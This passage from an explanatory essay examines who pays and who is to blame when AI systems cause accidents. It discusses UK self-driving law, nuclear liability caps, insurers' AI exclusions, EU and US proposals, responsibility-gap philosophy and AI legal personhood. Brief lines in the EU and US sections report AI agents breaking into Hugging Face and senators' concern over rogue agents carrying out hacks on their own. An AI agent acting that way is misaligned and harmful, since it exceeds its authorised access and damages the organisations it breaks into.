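Contracts may also prevent an airline from recovering what it has paid. The Convention preserves any existing right of recourse but doesn't create one, and aircraft sales contracts often restrict that right.

### Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate people injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself. A cyclist hit by a car driving itself has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that its software was defective or that anyone was careless.

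The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unlike an ordinary driver who causes a crash and has only liability cover. The policy may exclude an owner's claim if they tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, but the insurer would still have to pay the cyclist.

After paying, the insurer can claim from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer, but it has to prove a defect or negligence. If it can't, car owners bear the cost through their premiums. Even so, an insurer with thousands of similar claims can pay for experts and notice a pattern much more easily than one cyclist can.

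The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) deals with offences and safety. The government can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type, but only if the car can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorisation needs a company, usually the manufacturer or developer, that is responsible for how the car drives.

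While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't in the time allowed. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes the company as primarily responsible for the driving offences. In practice the company would mostly answer to a regulator, which can fine it, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

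This arrangement avoids part of what went wrong after the crash in Tempe, where only the person in the seat, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a criminal charge. But it wouldn't have protected her, because the immunity covers people using authorised cars and she was testing a prototype.

Much of the scheme isn't in force yet:

- The 2018 Act is in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms, but it covers only vehicles that the government has formally recognised as self-driving.
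- Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services, such as driverless taxis, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.
- From 7 January 2027, companies may not market driver-assistance systems as self-driving, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports. This targets the kind of overconfidence that the plaintiffs blamed on Tesla in the Florida case.
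- The government aims to implement the rest, including authorisation and the immunity that depends on it, in the second half of 2027, according to Burges Salmon's *Accelerating automated vehicles*.

### Nuclear operators and the cap on their liability

Nuclear law goes further and prevents victims from claiming against anyone but the named payer, a rule lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims can't sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve.

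Channelling began partly because suppliers wouldn't sell parts if one mistake could bankrupt them. It also helps insurers, whose funds are limited. If forty suppliers each needed cover for the same meltdown, insurers would have to split those funds among forty policies. When only one company is liable, they can put all the funds into one policy.

The operator usually gets a cap on its liability in return. The Paris Convention makes the operator liable for at least €700 million and requires it to have insurance or other funds ready for that amount. Countries that have joined a supplementary treaty add public money, up to a total of €1.5 billion. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the other reactor operators contribute after a serious accident, which brings the pool to about $16 billion.

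*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for developers of the most advanced AI models. They would have strict, exclusive and capped liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a cap rewards carelessness less than it seems to. Suppose an AI catastrophe causes $20 billion of damage and the developer is worth $3 billion. The victims get at most $3 billion if liability is unlimited and the developer has no insurance, but they get $5 billion if liability is capped at that amount and the developer must insure all of it.

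Victims would still be $15 billion short. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) criticizes Price-Anderson for this, because the cap limits compensation but not the harm. Unlimited liability doesn't solve the problem either. Japan sets no cap, but it required only ¥120 billion of cover for a plant like Fukushima. The operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 accident, over eighty times the required cover, and could do so only because the state provided the money.

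*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether governments should offer such support to AI companies. Public money for nuclear power or vaccines pays for something that benefits almost everyone, but it is less obvious that a private AI product does.

Channelling would also work badly for ordinary engineering accidents. If only the developer could be liable for the landing accident, an airline that had ignored ten reports of near misses would owe nothing. Under the Paris Convention, the nuclear operator can recover its money only from someone who caused the damage deliberately or agreed by contract to pay, and the same rule here would protect many careless people from any claim.

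### Developers, operators or a fund

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply. That is a good start, but a legislature also has to consider who can get insurance and who can pay.

| Who pays first | Ability to prevent accidents | Insurance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can fix every copy of the model but can't control each use | Difficult if one flaw can injure many customers' clients at once | Ample at a large laboratory, scarce at a start-up |
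| Operator | Can train staff and stop using the system but can't fix the model | Often available for aircraft, vehicles and factories | Ample at a large airline, scarce for a hobbyist |
| Operator's compulsory insurer | Can charge careless customers more | Is the insurance | Reliable up to the policy limit |
| Industry or public fund | Little, unless contributions depend on safety | Not needed | Depends on the levy or the government |

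In the landing accident, the developer could eventually retrain the model for every aircraft that uses it. The airline could act that same afternoon by telling its crews to land by hand at airports with the new lights. A rule that let either of them pay nothing would give that company less reason to take its precaution.

A developer's liability can be hard to insure because one flaw in its AI model can cause many accidents at once. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident costing $10 million. An insurer covering all of them expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the accidents are independent, it will pay $40 million or less in more than 99% of years. If the factories instead share an AI model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a flaw that makes them all fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able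 to pay $10 billion in a single year.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated AI camera passes thousands of faulty parts before anyone notices. The insurer then faces thousands of identical claims instead of one. A rule that makes the factories pay spreads these claims over many policies, but it doesn't help an insurer that sold all of those policies.

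A fund can pay victims even when no company can. The United States taxes routine vaccines 75 cents per dose for each disease they prevent, and uses the money to compensate people the vaccines injure. However, a flat charge costs a careful company as much as a careless one. A fund for AI accidents would need to charge each company according to its record, which is hard when there have been few accidents.

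For machines that injure people in separate accidents, the best choice is probably to make the operator liable first, require it to carry insurance, and protect its right to recover the money from the developer. The victim can then claim from an insured company that was present at the accident. This depends on operators being able to recover from developers, so legislators should be wary of contracts that let developers avoid paying. If a flaw could injure people in thousands of places at once, the operators' insurers might run out of money, and a pool funded by developers would make more sense.

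### Insurers' AI exclusions

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI accidents like any others. Lyons compares this to the early years of hacking, when insurers found they were covering losses they had never priced. They then excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

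The same thing has begun to happen with AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise out of generative AI.
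- CG 40 48 excludes only the harms such as defamation.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from a company's products and finished work.

The first and last matter most for engineering. Lyons reports a broad definition of generative AI, which covers a machine-learning system able to create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A chatbot that calculates the size of a beam plainly qualifies. A model that tells an autopilot where the runway is might qualify too, since its answer is arguably a response. (Airlines buy separate aviation insurance, so these exclusions affect factories and construction firms more.)

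"Arising out of" could cause just as many disputes, because many American courts read it to require only some causal connection. Suppose the AI-designed joint in the footbridge breaks because the foundry used bad steel. The insurer could argue that the bridge wouldn't have had that joint without AI. The policyholder would answer that bad steel would have broken any joint.

It will become clear how common the exclusions are only as policies come up for renewal, but a lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover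 an engineer's mistakes.

Some in the industry think broad exclusions are a mistake. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often mixed up with older risks and can't be separated from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The footbridge supports Studer's point. But the small number of claims Doyle mentioned doesn't reassure an insurer that fears one enormous loss.

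When an exclusion applies, the policyholder still owes the same amount but has to pay it from its own money, and a small firm may go bankrupt before it pays. Compulsory insurance protects victims better, as long as the law prevents insurers from using an exclusion to refuse them payment.

### The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission took a more cautious approach in the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, since the proposal didn't name in advance who must pay, but it would have helped them do so. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did.

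Suppose the steel company had sued the developer of its crane's AI over the wrecked furnace, a loss outside the EU's new product liability directive. Under the proposal, it would have had to prove that:

1. the developer broke a duty meant to prevent such damage, for instance by skipping required tests;
2. this was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did;
3. what the AI did wrecked the furnace.

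The court would then have presumed that the skipped tests caused the AI's mistake, unless the developer disproved it. The steel company could have won without explaining why the model released the load. After five years, the Commission would have considered whether some operators needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who wants AI companies to be liable as other manufacturers are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that she also wants rules covering the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company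 Hugging Face that summer.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that Europe was falling behind American and Chinese developers. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive, but national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the product liability directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

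The new product liability directive already treats software much like a phone charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds. The remaining gap is narrower, mainly business losses like the furnace and perhaps harm from systems a company is still testing. Kokalari's reply doesn't address that gap, since the AI Act mainly regulates safety and punishes violations. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines don't compensate victims. Síkela's explanation is about what governments would accept, and gives no reason to think the withdrawn rules were bad.

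Reviving the directive would help people and companies that can prove carelessness but not causation. It would not help someone injured by a careful company, because the proposal did not create strict liability. Making AI companies pay regardless of fault would require a different law.

### American proposals

Members of the US Senate have proposed both more and less liability for developers. Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when others misuse it or when it acts on its own. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, Stanciuc reports.

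Two earlier bills would affect engineering more directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so injured people could sue a developer for a defective design. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, which could help the firm that sealed the footbridge's drawings recover money from the software vendor.

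The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would do almost the opposite. It would protect developers from most civil claims over mistakes made by AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use in their work, if the developers published how their models work and where they fail. Supporters can fairly argue that a professional who knows a tool's limits is the best person to check its output, and that the bill would give developers a reason to publish those limits.

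For the footbridge, however, it would leave the engineer's firm to bear the whole cost of a mistake in the program. If the firm's insurance also excluded AI, a pedestrian hurt in the collapse could win a lawsuit against the firm and still not get paid.

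## Whether anyone is to blame: the responsibility gap

Suppose the pedestrian does get paid, because the law required someone to carry insurance that covers AI. The money pays the hospital bills, but it may come from an insurer that did nothing wrong, and the pedestrian may still want to know whose fault the collapse was. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, it will sometimes be nobody's fault, and they call this a responsibility gap.

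### Three versions of the argument

The name comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary objects. If someone lights a candle and burns down the house, that person is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do about them.
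2. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn from passenger traffic by trial and error. They have to make some mistakes to improve. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

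Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons but reached the opposite conclusion, that armies should not use them. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. But the designers built the aircraft to make its own decisions, the commanding officer could not control what it decided, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

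Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that injured people look for a wrongdoer to punish, but a robot can't deserve punishment and there may be no human who does. Danaher considers this "retribution gap" much harder to fill than a gap in compensation. A legislature can decide who pays compensation, but it can't make an innocent person deserve prison. After the crash in Tempe, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving test vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Such anger is a good reason to expect trouble, though it doesn't prove that anyone deserves to be punished.

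### What people can foresee and control

Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted what the lift would do that day, but people still decide whether to install a learning system, where to use it and what limits to put on it. The lift's manufacturer could have limited the worst outcome, without predicting any single journey, by adding an ordinary timer that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

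Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make a similar point about managers in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*: the head of a car company can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

People can also foresee a kind of mistake without knowing when it will happen. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. Suppose it examines 50,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have cancer. If it misses one cancer in 1,000 and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, the designers should expect about one missed cancer and 2,450 false alarms. They can't know in advance which patients will be misdiagnosed, but they chose the balance between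 missed cancers and false alarms and can be asked to defend it.

Matthias replies that a statistic can't guarantee that no error will occur, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when one does. But people can be responsible without being able to foresee exactly what will happen. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in 500 can't guarantee that the next patient will survive, but is still responsible for recommending the operation to someone who didn't need it.

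Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argue that the focus on knowledge and control is a distraction. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people have limited insight into and control over their own behaviour, yet people still hold one another responsible. In their view, the important difference between people and AI systems is that only people are vulnerable to one another's blame.

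### When the company is responsible

Matthias looks for an individual or a manufacturer with enough control over a particular act, but organisations can also be responsible for how they make decisions. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, discusses a case that didn't involve AI, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts punished nobody in proportion to the disaster. Britain later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a company can be guilty if a gross failure in how it organised its activities caused a death and senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. Prosecutors don't have to find one manager who is personally guilty of manslaughter.

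A committee can also make a decision that none of its members supports. The survey's example is about a pay cut to fund safety equipment, but the same could happen when three engineers decide whether to release an AI-operated crane. Their company's rule is to release it if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| | Is the training data adequate? | Are the tests adequate? | Is the supervision adequate? | Would this person release it? |
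|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule says release |

If the crane kills someone, each engineer can truthfully say they thought it was unsafe. The company can still be blamed for a rule that allowed the crane's release, and so can whoever wrote the rule. The engineers are partly to blame too, since any of them could have pointed out the problem.

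### The sceptics and their critics

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted, she is still plainly to blame, despite the vehicle's autonomy. So is anyone who knowingly takes a high risk or intends to cause harm. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only where everybody took proper care.

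On Königs's account, careless developers would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. If that is right, many writers are wrong to worry that the gap will leave nobody to blame and so make developers careless.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument that killing people in war when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin". Königs replies that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and that this might sometimes require autonomous weapons. His reply depends on the weapons making fewer mistakes than soldiers.

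Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises the reasoning. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken, and there is still no gap. The second half of this argument describes the same situation that worried Matthias and gives it another name. Danaher accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, because they can spare people choices in which every option is terrible.

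Some of the disagreement is about words. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that it makes no sense to say that a responsibility gap exists but is not a problem. Königs had anticipated this objection, writing that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, he would simply say that there are no gaps.

A better objection is that nobody has settled what proper care means for a learning system. In 2016, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have accepted standards of care for bridges but not yet for AI. If technical experts set the standard for themselves, they may honestly conclude that they did enough when the public would have expected more. The same objection applies to Königs, whose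 view depends on telling careful developers from careless ones.

A court can set the standard after the accident, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Such a standard can be a fair basis for compensation but is a weaker basis for blame if nobody involved could have known what the court would require.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which can also arise with software that doesn't learn. The examples here apply them to the landing accident.

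| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear in the landing accident |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every party has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The pilot can't explain why the aircraft was heading for the taxiway |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The certifying authority can't explain its approval without the developer's help |
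| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The developer's staff think unusual lighting is the manufacturer's concern |

*Responsibility Gaps* objects that these problems have different causes and may need different solutions. Rules that make AI easier to explain might help the authority answer questions from the public, but they wouldn't give the truck driver somebody to blame. This is a fair criticism of treating the four as one problem, but the list is still useful to engineers and managers because they can address the last three before anyone is hurt. For example, the developer could name an employee who has to follow up every warning it sends to a customer.

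### Meaningful human control

To address all four gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, which sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations:

- Tracking: the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
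- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use understands what the system can and can't do. That person also knows that others may fairly ask them to answer for it, and is able to live up to that role.

A person can be at the controls without meeting these conditions, and others far away can share control. In the Tempe crash, the safety driver could have braked. But Uber had chosen to test an unfinished system on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities therefore bear some moral responsibility for the death and owe the public an explanation.

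Engineers can partly build meaningful human control into the steelworks crane by making it stop when someone walks under the load, giving the supervisor enough warning to act, and preventing the model from changing itself after the tests. Such control doesn't always require constant supervision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a driverless car could be under meaningful human control in a dedicated lane with clear signs, where it can respond to everything relevant. They doubt that this is possible for systems that reprogram themselves in ways nobody can show to be faithful to people's reasons.

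Simulator tests can show whether the supervisor can do the job, but it is much harder to test whether a manager will stop production when a supervisor reports a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "technical solutionism", the belief that better technology alone can solve such problems. They don't think explainable AI is enough, or even always necessary, because a manager who knows a system is unpredictable can be responsible for using it anyway.

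Tracking also requires someone to choose whose reasons count. Suppose the workers want the crane to stop whenever anyone comes within five metres, while the production manager wants two metres because stoppages are expensive. Engineers can program either distance and estimate how many injuries and delays would result, but the company, a regulator or a legislature still has to decide how much delay to accept for the workers' safety.

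Somebody could also volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A general who had signed such a promise would have a strong reason to demand better tests before a deployment, and could be obliged to resign or apologise after a disaster. But the promise couldn't make the general guilty of an attack that he or she had done everything possible to prevent. If the person who signs is too junior to refuse the deployment, the promise merely creates a moral crumple zone, because that person has agreed in advance to take the blame for a decision he or she couldn't control.

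### A death after everyone took care

Suppose an AI-operated lorry kills a man crossing a road at dawn. The developer had tested the model for years, paid outsiders to look for weaknesses and published what they found. The manufacturer had added a separate radar that could apply the brakes. The operator used only approved roads and cleaned the sensors every day, and the regulator had examined all the evidence. Low sun, ice on a metal barrier and the ladder the man was carrying made both the AI and the radar treat him as part of the roadside, and no reasonable set of tests would have included that combination.

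People already accept that some deaths are nobody's fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, where a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, but he doesn't call this a responsibility gap. If an AI-operated lorry killed a child even though everyone involved had been just as careful, it is hard to see why the lack of a culprit should be more troubling because the machine had learned its behaviour.

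One reason it feels different is that the lorry's mistake is one people usually associate with carelessness. A human driver who hit a man in plain view would probably not have been paying attention. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition of a responsibility gap, which exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. But the human driver would deserve blame for failing to look, and nobody in the lorry case was at fault in a comparable way.

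The number of lorries also matters. Williams's driver has one unlucky accident, but a company with 10,000 AI-operated lorries may know that they will kill about two people a year in ways nobody can predict. If human drivers would have killed ten on the same routes, the company has a strong justification for using the lorries, but the two deaths are still an expected result of its decision. It is fair to ask the company to defend that decision to the dead man's family, even if it can't explain why he was the one who died.

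Kiener argues that the family is owed something even when nobody was at fault. In his view, people are morally answerable for harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Williams's driver met that duty, but he should still acknowledge to the parents his part in the death, explain what happened, even if he can say only that he did his best, and perhaps apologise. Kiener applies this to everyone who contributed to an AI accident, including engineers, testers, regulators and users. On that view, AI accidents produce an abundance of responsibility, and the difficulty is how to deal with it in practice.

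This describes well what decent people do after an accident, and it gives the family more than an insurance payment does. It doesn't fill Danaher's retribution gap, because an explanation from a blameless engineer doesn't provide a culprit. Each of a hundred contributors may also leave the explaining to the others. The company that runs the lorries could be required to find out what happened and tell the family on everyone's behalf.

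The excuse also stops working once the company learns that low sun and a ladder can cause an accident, because sending unmodified lorries out at dawn is then no longer careful. If the same thing kills someone a month later, somebody will probably be to blame. Every defendant would like to say that everyone took care, so people should accept that description only after a proper investigation. It wouldn't fit the landing accident, since the developer says it had warned the manufacturer about unusual lighting.

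### Making the AI system a legal person

Some reformers would fill the gap by making the AI system itself legally liable. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), AI systems are legally objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. The law recognises two very different kinds of person: human beings, who have rights because of what they are, and companies, which the law creates as persons mainly to organise rights and debts among people.

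The proposals about compensation would usually give AI a legal status like a company's. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

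Giving AI systems legal personality would have some advantages. An injured person would know whom to sue without working out which of several companies made the mistake. The system could hold its own insurance, which would remain in place if the operator went bankrupt. Personality might also let victims in England rely on vicarious liability, which doesn't currently cover software, though a court would then have to decide what counts as carelessness by software.

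Critics object that the system would own only what a company chose to give it. Suppose a company runs its crane through an electronic person with $1 million, and the crane causes $10 million of injuries. If only the electronic person is liable, the victims go uncompensated for $9 million, even if the company is worth $500 million. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use such arrangements to shield themselves from liability.

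Owners have already used ordinary companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies said to have the same owner, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court ruled that the company's lack of money was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable. If the law treated AI systems as "electronic persons", an operator could in effect put each cab in a separate company.

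A legislature could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well, or by requiring the electronic person to have enough insurance. But keeping the company liable mostly gives victims the claim they had before, and under the insurance requirement the insurer pays them. The legislature could require the operator to buy the same insurance without creating a new kind of person. It could also make employers liable for their software's mistakes.

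Giving AI systems legal personality would do even less to address blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that some AI systems could deserve blame in a limited sense, because their behaviour can show how much they care about what matters morally. Even if that is right, a company would have supplied the money for any fine, and few bereaved families would feel that deleting a program had punished anyone.

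Giving an AI system the legal status of a natural person would raise other problems. Alexander and colleagues note that this status normally brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. They think the law may one day have to consider it for some advanced systems, for reasons that go well beyond compensation. It would be absurd for a crane or a landing-guidance system, because investigators need to be able to switch the machine off and take it apart after a fatal accident.
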